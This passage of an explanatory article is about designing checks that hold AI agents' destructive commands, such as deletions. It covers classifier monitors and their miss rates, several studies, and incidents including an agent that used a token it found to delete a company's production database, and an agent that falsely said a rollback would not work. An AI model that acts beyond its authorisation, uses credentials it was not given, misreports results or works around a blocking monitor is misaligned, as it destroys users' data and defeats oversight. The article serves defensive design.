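The first and last labels make the rule predictable. An upload always needs approval, whatever the agent thinks of it, and scrolling never does. The middle label exists because the type of action often doesn't determine whether approval is needed. Clicking a button, for example, can open a menu or place an order.

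The problem is worse with shell commands, because the same tool can list a folder or erase it. Even the same deletion command may be harmless on a folder of temporary files the agent just created and disastrous on one that holds the only copy of someone's records. A developer who labels the whole tool would have to choose "maybe" and leave nearly everything to the second model. It is better to label each command, so that the agent always lists files without stopping, always stops before deleting a database, and sends only the uncertain cases to the model.

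Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. The agent never needs approval to read or search files, or to make edits inside the project folder, which the user can normally reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier model, which decides whether to block each one. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

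By default, the published rules for this classifier block commands that overwrite a project's history, delete cloud storage in bulk, or change shared resources that the agent did not create. They also require the user to have authorised the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

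The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic found that adding these made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Withholding the user's messages too made it miss even fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested. If the agent hides a deletion in a script, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does, whereas a simple search for deletion commands would miss the deletion.

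Anthropic tested this trigger on 52 actions that its agents had attempted and that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17 per cent through, though the sample is small and the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its experiment suggests that this works only if they read the command.

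### Ten thousand commands

The rarer dangerous commands are, the more harmless ones a check stops for each dangerous one it catches. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the quick first stage of its classifier blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the full two-stage check blocked 0.4 per cent. The first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 unwanted actions, and the full check missed 17 per cent. The table applies these rates to an invented example in which an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous.

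| The harness stops at | False stops | Dangerous commands stopped | Total stops for each dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 9,990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Whatever the first stage flags | 849 | 9.3 | 92 |
| Whatever the full check blocks | 40 | 8.3 | 6 |

If the agent stops at every command, someone has to answer each time, which would take nearly 14 hours at five seconds per answer. A person who did as well as the paid testers would reject only one or two of the ten dangerous commands. The full check would prevent more of them from running, even though it stops the agent at fewer.

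Of the two stages, the full check causes about 809 fewer false stops but lets through about one more dangerous command. It is the better choice only if that command would do less harm than roughly 780 false stops. This is true if the command deletes a temporary file, but not if it deletes a company's customer database.

An agent should probably have a separate, very narrow rule for the worst commands, just as a short checklist keeps its killer items. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous. If 30 of the 10,000 could destroy something that nobody can restore, and those 30 include eight of the dangerous ones, a rule that always stops at them would cause 22 false stops. It would miss the other two dangerous commands, but a broader check might still catch them. Because the rule always applies, a classifier cannot waive the stop by mistaking a vague remark for consent.

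As dangerous commands become rarer, a larger share of stops are false. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the full check would still produce about 40 false stops, and roughly one stop in 49 would be genuine instead of one in six. The person answering would again learn to expect that nothing was wrong. A safer agent therefore needs a narrower trigger if people are to keep paying attention to its stops.

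A false stop is also less disruptive if the agent can often handle it without a person. In auto mode, the harness returns a blocked command to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the work. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This interrupts the user less often, but it gives the agent more than one chance to find a harmful command that the classifier accepts.

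### Checking at the last moment

Degani and Wiener wanted cockpit crews to check critical items early because pilots near the runway are busy and the aircraft keeps moving. An AI agent's command, however, can wait in the harness, so the agent can usually take as long over a check immediately before the command as it could have done an hour earlier.

The formulas used earlier for takeoff checks also show the benefit of checking late. If the agent can check equally well at either time, the chance that an error remains is *k*(1 − *m*) lower after a late check than after an early one, where *k* is the chance of a new error after the early check and *m* is the share of errors that either check misses. With the earlier figures for a setting that changes on one flight in ten, an early check leaves an error in one case in 952, and an unhurried late check in one in 10,000.

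For an agent, *k* covers everything that may have changed since an earlier check. For example, a colleague may have saved new work in a folder that was empty when the session began. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the project before any command that could discard unsaved changes, such as a reset to an earlier version.

The last safe moment to stop may come several commands before the one that looks most dangerous. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Each command would have been reasonable if the whole plan had worked, so the agent had to stop before the cancellation and check that it could complete the booking, just as surgical teams stop to run checks before the first cut.

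A check made just before an action can also go out of date if the user takes too long to approve the action. If the harness asks a user to approve a deletion and the user replies an hour later, other people or programs may have changed the files since the check. The harness should therefore repeat the check before it runs the command.

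## What an agent's check should ask, and who should answer

After the harness stops a destructive command, the command still has to be examined. In a cockpit, a pilot answers a checklist item by looking at an instrument. For an agent, the designer has to choose the questions and decide whether each should be answered by ordinary code, the model that proposed the command, another model or a person.

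### Reviewing a command or leading the work

In a do-confirm check, the agent decides what to do and writes the command, then the harness holds the command while a checker goes through questions about it. Unlike a pilot's do-confirm check, this one happens before the command runs, so the checker can still stop an irreversible step.

In a read-do check, the harness leads the agent through fixed steps and releases each one only when the previous step has produced its result. To clear out a folder of old photographs, the steps might be:

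1. Look: list the files, with their number and dates.
2. Dry run: run the deletion in a mode that reports what it would remove without removing anything.
3. Back up: copy the files elsewhere and open some of the copies.
4. Execute: delete exactly the files that the dry run listed.

Read-do suits a known procedure whose order matters, such as backing up data before deleting it. Do-confirm suits commands that the agent composes for jobs nobody foresaw, since a designer can't write steps for every job in advance. The harness can also combine the formats by starting the read-do procedure if a do-confirm check finds no backup.

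A check can do harm if it changes how the agent works. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents on 500 real software problems. An agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5 per cent unaided. In one version, the harness generated three possible actions at each step and had the model pick one, without telling the agent beforehand, and the agent solved 76.2 per cent. In another, the agent knew that a verifier would choose and had to write different alternatives itself. It solved 70.2 per cent, and its work differed most from normal in the early stages, when it would usually move from exploring the code to fixing it.

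Each version had only one run, and writing alternatives is different from following steps. Still, the result is a reason to use do-confirm by default and keep read-do for the few procedures that need a fixed order.

### What code can settle

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how many faulty shell commands a program can catch without a model. The test had 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. One-fifth were valid examples from a public collection, and the rest were split equally among four kinds of error. The checker used the shell's parser to find broken syntax, looked up whether each tool was installed, and compared the command's options with the tool's help text.

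| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Tool does not exist | 100% |
| Broken syntax | 100% |
| Invalid long option | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option | 91.6% |
| All errors | 95.8% |

The checker also rejected 10 per cent of the valid commands. All 198 false alarms involved valid options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. The syntax and tool checks alone raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors.

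Those perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Althoubi had already used the same parser and lookup to confirm that the commands were invalid. The checker could hardly miss them. The two exact checks caught half of the errors because two of the four equal-sized groups of errors were of the kind they detect.

As with Anthropic's classifier, false alarms would outnumber real catches in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would catch about 96 of them and raise 990 false alarms. Althoubi reduced the false-alarm rate to 7 per cent by having the checker give no verdict on one ambiguous type of option, but that would still leave 693 false alarms. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and issuing a warning when an option looks wrong.

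Althoubi tested the checker on artificial errors and on only 42 commands written by a Claude model, all of them valid, so the study can't show how many real mistakes the checker would catch. The checker also doesn't test whether a command does what was intended, so a correctly written command to erase the wrong folder passes every check.

Althoubi's second experiment, on edits to program files, is more relevant to choosing the right target. It compared edits that identify their target by position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", with edits that quote the text to be replaced. After the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number changed the wrong text in 99.1 per cent of trials and reported no error. Edits that required an exact match never changed the wrong place. If they could not find the quoted text, they failed visibly, and the agent could try again.

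A stricter method, which refuses any ambiguous match, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it completed only 51 per cent of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98 per cent for a looser method. That trade-off is reasonable when a wrong edit would be hard to undo.

A command to delete "the last five files in the list" has the same weakness as an edit by line number. If a new file arrives after the check, the command deletes a file nobody checked. Deleting the five files by name avoids this, and also recording their size or a digital fingerprint would reveal whether anyone had changed them.

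### Turning a policy into questions

It is harder for code to determine whether a customer asked to cancel a flight or only asked what cancelling would cost, because the evidence is in the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a harness that runs two kinds of check before a command changes a record. Code checks whatever the stored data can establish, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation.

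One of the trials used 50 tasks in which an agent books, changes and cancels flights for a simulated airline customer. Beforehand, Claude Opus 4.6 used the airline's written policy to write 86 questions about six kinds of command, along with the code and a rule for combining the answers. For a cancellation, the code calculates the hours since the booking. The questions include whether the customer asked to cancel, and whether the agent listed the details and received a clear yes.

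The airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. The check should therefore join the conditions with "or", because a list of required items would mean that all four had to hold.

The questions go to Kev, a model that gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if Kev's probability for "yes" is 5 per cent or less. If the check finds a problem, the harness returns the command to the agent with the reason. The table shows how many tasks an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed with different parts of the check.

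| Check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every command sent back once without a check | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

Code did most of the work. Adding the questions to it gained only two tasks in a single run, which could be chance.

Results with other models were mixed. The share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all three runs rose for four models and fell for two. On telephone support tasks, where JevAct also checked whether the agent was giving up too early, all eight models improved. But that gain disappeared in a test with a different model playing the customer.

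JevAct has some defaults that would be unsafe for destructive commands. After sending a command back twice, it runs whatever the agent proposes next without checking it. If the checking code crashes, the harness proceeds as if there was no violation. These defaults keep a customer service agent from getting stuck, but a harness protecting irreplaceable data should keep the command blocked until someone resolves the problem.

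### Asking about this request

A command can comply with every policy and still be wrong for the user. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 proposed changes, of which 101 were incorrect. The compiled questions covered the airline's policy but not what the customer had asked for, so even perfect answers would have exposed only 59 of the incorrect changes and missed the other 42. Kev flagged 32 of the incorrect changes and two of the 159 correct ones.

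Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, give their agents three more general questions to settle before any consequential action, such as deleting, sending or publishing something:

- Did the user authorise this exact target?
- What justifies these exact parameters (the settings in the command)?
- Is the object already in a valid state for the intended result?

For the folder of photographs, the first question is whether the user meant this folder, and the second is why the command covers everything before 2020 rather than, say, before 2018. The third matters most when the agent uses something that already exists. For example, an agent about to restore files from a backup should first check that the backup is readable, because restoring from it will not repair it.

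Cheng and colleagues tested these questions only as part of a larger system, so their separate effect is unknown. One of the study's cases shows that a model can recognise a doubt and act anyway. A user asked an agent to deal with power cuts in the northern sector of a city. The available records listed Sectors 1, 2 and 3, and the agent noted that it was unclear which was the northern one. It then sent a maintenance team to Sector 1 and tried to restore power there.

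The check needs a rule for uncertain answers. If the agent can't establish what a command will act on, the harness should keep the command blocked while the agent looks for more information or asks the user.

### The number and order of questions

Models also do worse with very long lists, although the limit is much higher than for pilots. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. At 500, the best model included only 68 per cent. The models were also more likely to include keywords that came earlier in the list, which supports Degani and Wiener's advice to put the most critical items first.

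Including a keyword is easier than checking a fact, but newer models can probably handle more instructions than those from 2025. A check with five or ten questions is unlikely to fail because of its length alone, though the agent may also be following pages of project rules and user instructions. The harness can reduce the number of instructions the agent has to handle at once by asking one question at a time and waiting for the answer. This also keeps the agent's place in the list.

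Each extra question can also raise false alarms. Suppose each question wrongly stops 1 per cent of correct commands, independently of the others. Five questions would then stop about 5 per cent of correct commands, and 20 would stop about 18 per cent. JevAct dropped any question for which Kev confidently reported a violation on more than 10 per cent of the logged commands of the type it covered. JevAct argues that real violations are rare, so a question that flags so many commands is probably asking about something Kev can't read from the conversation or something the policy doesn't require. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

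Airlines could use a similar test to shorten a checklist, but it might remove a useful question. A question may fail often because the agent often makes the mistake it checks for. The researchers filtered the airline questions without knowing which commands were correct, so they could have removed a question like this. A designer should read some of the commands a question flagged before dropping the question.

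The checks should also run in an order that saves effort. Althoubi's checks took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once the program had read a tool's help text, so a harness can run checks like these before it calls another model or interrupts a person. If the folder doesn't exist, neither the model nor the person needs to consider whether the user wanted to delete it.

### Fresh output as the answer

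A model can write "verified" without looking, just as a pilot can say "set" without looking. The answer should therefore be fresh tool output, such as the number of files, their total size or the time of the latest backup. The harness should run the query itself, because a model can repeat an old result or invent one.

A question should also distinguish between something the agent has ruled out and something it has never examined. The JevAct researchers found this problem in their telephone support checklist, which included a step to turn on roaming so the phone could work on other networks. The first wording counted the step as settled if the user was not travelling, so it could seem settled even when nobody had asked about travel. The researchers changed the instructions so that a condition nobody had discussed stayed open, and the checklist gained a separate step for asking whether the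 user was travelling.

Before an agent deletes data, "no problem with the backup" is a poor answer to a check because it could mean that the agent tested the backup or that it never looked for one.

Fresh output is useful only if something compares it with the expected result. In the power-cut case, the tool first reported that it had dispatched the maintenance team. When the agent listed the sectors again to verify its work, the new record gave "maintenance dispatched" as false, but the agent still told the user that the team was on its way. A harness could have compared the second output with the expected value and returned the mismatch to the agent.

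An agent can also check its work correctly and then change it before submitting. Zou and colleagues describe four attempts to repair a fault in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. In all four, the agent fixed the code, regenerated a second file that the fix required, and passed its tests. In two of them, it then restored the old version of the second file or left the new one out, so the repair it submitted was different from the one it had tested, and it failed.

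The same thing can happen between a dry run and a deletion. If the agent runs a dry run on one folder and then edits the command, the old output doesn't show what the new command will delete. The harness should discard the answers whenever the command changes. It should also record which files the dry run covered and limit the deletion to those files.

### A new checklist for each action

Fixed questions can't cover every command, so the most elaborate version of SWE-Verifier, the system that Zou and colleagues built, writes a new checklist for each action the agent proposes. In all versions, a small model first scores the proposed action. If the score is low, the harness generates alternatives, and the small model scores them and picks one. In the checklist version, the model scores each action, including any alternatives, by writing a checklist with items marked "must", "should" or "nice"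 and then rating the action against each item.

The table shows the share of the 500 software problems that two agents solved, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 75.47% | 72.60% |
| Trained verifier without a checklist | 76.93% | 73.20% |
| Trained verifier with a two-stage checklist | 77.20% | 74.27% |

With the two-stage checklist, the verifier compared alternatives at fewer than 4 per cent of steps and added 9 to 13 per cent to the cost. But the checklist itself changed scores by only 0.27 percentage points for one agent and 1.07 for the other. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the study does not establish that writing a checklist helped. It also measured problems solved rather than harm avoided, so a verifier could score well and still approve an occasional disastrous deletion.

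The checklist's answers are also predictions. The small model reads the session so far and the proposed action, but it runs no queries and doesn't see what the action would do. It could list "check that a backup exists" and then give it a high score because a backup seems likely.

Zou and colleagues give one example in which a checklist seemed to improve the decision. An agent had to fix a program that mistook some Mercurial repositories, a type of code archive, for Git repositories. Two checkers without a checklist chose to overwrite an entire file with code that would have introduced or preserved a fault. A third, whose checklist included preserving existing behaviour, chose to run a harmless test first. The agent had already run essentially the same test, which confirmed the fault, yet the third checker's summary suggested that the program might already be working. This checker chose the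 safest available action, but seems to have done so partly because it misread the evidence.

### Who should be the second pilot

A model reviewing its own command has the same training and usually the same context as when it wrote it. If it misinterpreted the user the first time, it may well do so again, just as two pilots who share an expectation can both misread a valve.

In a repeated trial, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.27 per cent of the software problems when it chose among three of its own proposals at every step, compared with 75.47 per cent with no verification. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 72.67 per cent with self-review and 72.60 per cent without it. Self-review more than tripled the cost and produced no clear benefit.

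Self-review worked better when a separate model decided when to do it. On 202 of the problems, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.5 per cent without verification. When a small trained model chose about one step in 20 for review and MiniMax-M2.7 picked among its own proposals at those steps, it solved 73.3 per cent. That was slightly more than the 72.0 per cent it solved when the small model also picked among the proposals, but results varied by several points between runs, so the difference between the two reviewers is not reliable. Self-review in the earlier trial may have suffered more from poor timing than from the lack of an independent reviewer.

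Sending a command back without checking it can also help some models. In another airline trial, the JevAct researchers returned every proposed change once, whether or not it was correct. With GPT-4.1, this raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs only from 26 to 28 per cent, while the full check raised it to 40. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returning every change helped as much as the full check, raising the share from 32 to 42 per cent. An improvement after a review therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer found anything. A trial needs a comparison group whose commands are sent back without a real check.

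The airline study also allows a comparison between a model's own review and another model's. Every row except the first includes the code checks.

| Model answering the questions | GPT-4.1 as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | 64.7% |
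| Kev-27B | 72.0% | 68.0% |

Both agents did slightly worse when they answered the questions about their own commands than when the other agent's model answered them. But with only 50 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures, 70.0 and 65.3 per cent, for GPT-4.1 with Kev-27B.

The choice of model to answer the questions probably mattered so little because the code produced most of the gain. When the researchers replayed the 260 labelled changes, the smallest version of Kev flagged none of the 101 incorrect ones at the setting used in the trial. Yet agents with this version completed 66.0 and 68.7 per cent of the airline tasks.

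*The "think" tool*, a post that Anthropic published in March 2025, reports the most favourable result for a model checking itself. The tool gives Claude a place to write down its reasoning between actions, without retrieving information or changing anything. On an earlier version of the airline benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 37 per cent of tasks without the tool and 57 per cent with it when the prompt also included examples of listing the relevant rules, checking for missing information and comparing the plan with the policy. The tool helped much less without these examples. Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool, so they may account for much of the gain.

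Anthropic later updated the post to recommend extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning mode, over a separate tool in most cases. Both can help a model apply a rule already in its context, but the model can't use either to find out whether a file has changed since it last read it.

Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence for using a separate model. They gave an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guard, which is a small model trained to recognise unsafe actions. Their full system also included the three questions and a store of lessons that it updated after each task. The table covers 404 tasks that tested ordinary safety and did not focus on attacks.

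| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Agent with guard | 24.1% | 67.6% |
| Fixed harness with guard | 33.4% | 67.4% |
| Full system, updated during the trial | 26.9% | 69.2% |

The guard reduced unsafe outcomes by more than two-fifths, and the agent completed more tasks. On these tasks, the full system had slightly more unsafe outcomes than the guard alone. It did much better on another 620 tasks in which someone tried to trick the agent into misusing its tools. Across all 1,024 tasks, the full system had unsafe outcomes in 14.0 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for the agent alone and 24.1 per cent for the strongest competing system. It completed 76.1 per cent of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than that competitor.

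A separate guard can still share the agent's mistakes if it reads only what the agent wrote. A coded check is more independent because it can query the files or records directly, but it can't determine whether the user would accept losing them. Cheng and colleagues warn agents not to treat a "safe" verdict from the guard as evidence that the user authorised the action.

Only the user can settle some of these questions. But users can approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. A user is more likely to notice a problem if code has already dealt with the routine questions and the approval request shows a discrepancy. For example, the harness could show that the command would delete 48,000 photographs when the user had mentioned about 200.

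### Training the habit

Developers could also train models to check before they act. The two studies that used training trained a separate checker, not the agent's own model, so they show what a checker can learn but not whether an agent would learn to check before acting.

Zou and colleagues trained their small verifier on 30,000 actions. GPT-5.6, a larger model, had labelled each action after seeing its immediate result. The untrained verifier compared alternatives at 12.6 per cent of MiniMax-M2.7's steps, and the trained one with two-stage checklists did so at 3.4 per cent. The agent solved about as many problems with either. Training seems mainly to have taught the verifier when to intervene. On the set of 202 problems, the trained verifier without a checklist did worst when it had to compare alternatives at every step, and the agent solved 67.2 per cent, slightly less than with no verifier.

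Cheng and colleagues trained their guard on its own past decisions and their outcomes, penalizing it more for approving an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one. Over the 1,024 tasks, the trained guard reduced unsafe outcomes from 18.0 to 14.0 per cent. On 300 new tasks, the rate stayed at 7.7 per cent. A guard trained on more of the earlier tasks reduced it to 5.7 per cent.

On a separate benchmark, the trained guard recognised 75.5 per cent of unsafe cases, up from 72.8, but its recognition of safe cases fell slightly, from 89.6 to 88.4 per cent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag cases as unsafe.

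The written lessons also had mixed effects. On new tasks involving attacks, they reduced unsafe outcomes from 20 per cent to zero. On 100 new ordinary safety tasks, the system with the lessons had unsafe outcomes in 23 per cent, against 17 per cent for the fixed version. A growing collection of lessons can make an agent's decisions worse even when each lesson is sensible, such as the one drawn from the power-cut case, which was to report the observed state when it contradicts the expected one.

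Developers who train the agent itself should reward it for running the query, reading the result correctly and stopping when the result is wrong. If they reward it for writing "backup verified", it may learn to write the phrase without opening the backup. The training tasks should include some missing or damaged backups, so that the agent sometimes has to stop.

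## A worked check before deleting a production database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder and the hosting provider both published accounts. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an outside analysis, rates the public record as good enough to reconstruct the sequence of events.

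### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that he was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the separate copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting provider, Railway, keeps a database.

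The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's later explanation may not match what led to the command, but this one fits the task the agent was doing.

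The newest backup that PocketOS could reach was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps its own offsite disaster backups, whether or not a customer has set up any.

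Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF points out that even the narrowest token could delete any volume in its environment. A token limited to staging would therefore have protected the production database, but a production token created only to manage web addresses could still have deleted it.

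### Five items and their answers

The following list is an untested illustration based on this case, a few others and the research in earlier sections. It assumes that the harness has already held the command and runs the queries itself. Each item covers an error that can permanently destroy data, that agents have made or nearly made, and that other safeguards may not catch.

| Item | Query | Answer that stops the command |
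|---|---|---|
| 1. Which system does this connection reach? | Look up the target's ID and list every environment and service that uses it | A system the user did not name, or "unknown" |
| 2. What exactly will the command remove? | Do a dry run, or list and count the contents | Anything the user did not expect, or no count |
| 3. Whose words authorise this deletion? | Search the user's own messages for a request that names this target | No such request |
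| 4. Where and when did someone make the latest backup that this command cannot delete? | Fetch its date, its location and the result of the last test restore | No such backup, no successful test, or a backup too old for the user to accept |
| 5. Would a reversible step serve? | Look up whether the service can delay the deletion or disconnect the database | Yes |

For the first item, the agent compares the target with the system the user named, because accessing production is not always a mistake. In an anonymised example in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), two agents deleted tables from production systems, but the tables were temporary, and the developer had just created them and planned to rebuild them. A rule against all deletions in production would have blocked both deletions.

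The text of a command may not show which database it will affect. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. On one of these, Valkey, they kept the production data in database 0, where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent losses, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production. It used `FLUSHDB`, which doesn't name a database and empties whichever one the connection is using.

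The second item is needed because approving an exact shell command does not reveal which files it will delete, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes. In one of the tasks that Kaya and colleagues set, the user listed the tables an application used and told the agent to remove everything else, but the list left out a backup copy of the orders table. Across all tasks with the databases' default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent losses, and in 215 of them only that copy was lost. A list of what the command would remove gives the user a chance to notice such an omission.

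A dry run has to find its targets the same way the real deletion does. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's account, since removed from Reddit, of an agent clearing out a test folder. The folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other locations. The clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files, as well as the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to delete. A dry run that didn't follow the junctions would have listed only the expected files.

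The third item separates permission from access. The PocketOS token worked, but that didn't mean Crane had authorised the deletion. Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's credential in a table and restricted the agents' own accounts. Agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a request.

The fourth item requires more than the date of the latest backup or the agent's word. Railway's *Backups* documentation page includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." According to Fortune (2025), after a Replit agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, it told the founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data. The opposite error, reporting a backup that doesn't exist, would do more harm in a check before deletion.

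The fifth item depends on both what the command does and how the agent sends it. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted by a program's request disappeared immediately. A Railway employee explains the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion 11 days earlier. Railway has since added the delay to programs' requests, but someone should still test the recovery before relying on it. In another thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user reattached a volume during the delay, saw its status as "Ready", and still couldn't browse the data.

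Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "orders-archive", a production database that a new system has replaced. The table uses invented details to compare worthless answers with good ones.

| Item | Worthless answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The old database" | "Volume 71, production, orders-archive only. No service uses it." |
| 2 | "Old order data" | "14 tables, 2,310,448 rows. Last change on 3 March." |
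| 3 | "The user wants the old system gone" | "User's message at 10.42 today: 'Delete the orders-archive database.'" |
| 4 | "Daily backups are on" | "Copy made at 03.00 today, in a separate storage account. Test restore returned 2,310,448 rows." |
| 5 | "No, the task requires deletion" | "No. The team disconnected the database 14 days ago and nothing has failed. The service cannot delay a deletion." |

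An agent could write any of the worthless answers without running a query. The good answers contain details that the harness can compare with the command, the user's request or each other. For example, the row counts for items 2 and 4 should match.

### What happens after a pass

If all five answers are acceptable, the harness switches to a read-do procedure:

1. Copy the database to storage that the agent's credentials cannot delete from.
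2. Restore the copy to a temporary database and compare its row counts with the original.
3. Show the user the target's name and ID, the row count and the location of the copy, and ask for approval.
4. Look up the target again and repeat the count. If either result has changed, go back to the five items.
5. Delete the target by its ID. If the request fails, do not try another command.
6. List the remaining databases and run a simple query on one that should still be working.

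The final look comes after the approval because someone could connect a new service to the database while the user is deciding. Step 5 rules out a second command because an agent looking for another way to complete a deletion may choose a command that deletes more.

The harness handles confirmation in step 6 because the agent may not report what it did. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in at least 20 per cent of the trials where agents caused it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting.

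### The cost in tool calls

| Stage | Added tool calls |
|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Items 3 and 5, from stored messages and settings | 0 |
| Copying, restoring and counting | 3 |
| Final look | 2 |
| Confirmation | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** |

A deletion that passes therefore needs ten extra calls and one person's approval. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, 30 could destroy something irreplaceable, and eight were dangerous. If the check stopped all eight and let the other 22 through, it would add at most 244 calls, or about 2.4 per cent.

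The time matters more than the number of calls because restoring a large database can be slow. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose own agent deleted a production database in February 2026, now restores a backup automatically every night. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that creating the copy takes 20 to 30 minutes. A program then runs a simple query on the copy to check that it works. If the agent did this for all 22 deletions, it would wait 7 to 11 hours. If the database hadn't changed since a successful nightly test, the agent could skip the first two steps of the procedure, which would reduce the extra calls from ten to seven.

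### The PocketOS command against the list

| Item | Answer at PocketOS | Would it have stopped the command? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The volume held the production database, but the task was in staging | Yes |
| 2 | One volume of a certain size | Probably not |
| 3 | Nobody had asked for a deletion | Yes |
| 4 | The recent backups were on the same volume | Yes, if the query checked their location |
| 5 | The dashboard offered a 48-hour delay | Yes, but it might not have prevented the outage |

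The third item is the most convincing because the harness could have applied it without knowing anything about Railway's volumes, tokens or backups. The agent's instructions already included a similar rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent later cited this rule in its explanation to Crane. But a harness would have held the request until it found the words in which the user asked for the deletion.

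The second item would have done little on its own, because the answer would have been one volume, which is what the agent expected to delete. A large size might have looked suspicious, but only to someone who knew how big the staging database was.

The fifth item would have protected the data, but deleting the volume through the dashboard, with its delay, could still have taken PocketOS offline until someone noticed and reversed the deletion. The better reversible step was to leave the volume alone and ask Crane for the right credential.

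### The same list on a second case

A checklist written after one accident will fit that accident, so trying it on another is a fairer test. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began creating duplicates of systems that already existed. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

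He then gave the agent an archive from his old computer. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, and he let it continue. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automated backups and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

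Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the swapped state file directed the command at the production systems.

The first item might not have helped, because Grigorev had deliberately put both projects on shared infrastructure to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The third might not have stopped the deletion either, since he had asked for a clean-up and seen the agent announce the command. The second would have been the most useful here, though it was the least useful for PocketOS. Terraform can list what it would destroy without destroying anything, and that list would have included the production database. Grigorev would probably have objected, because earlier that evening he had stopped the agent when he saw that it was creating more than he expected.

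### How far hindsight flatters the list

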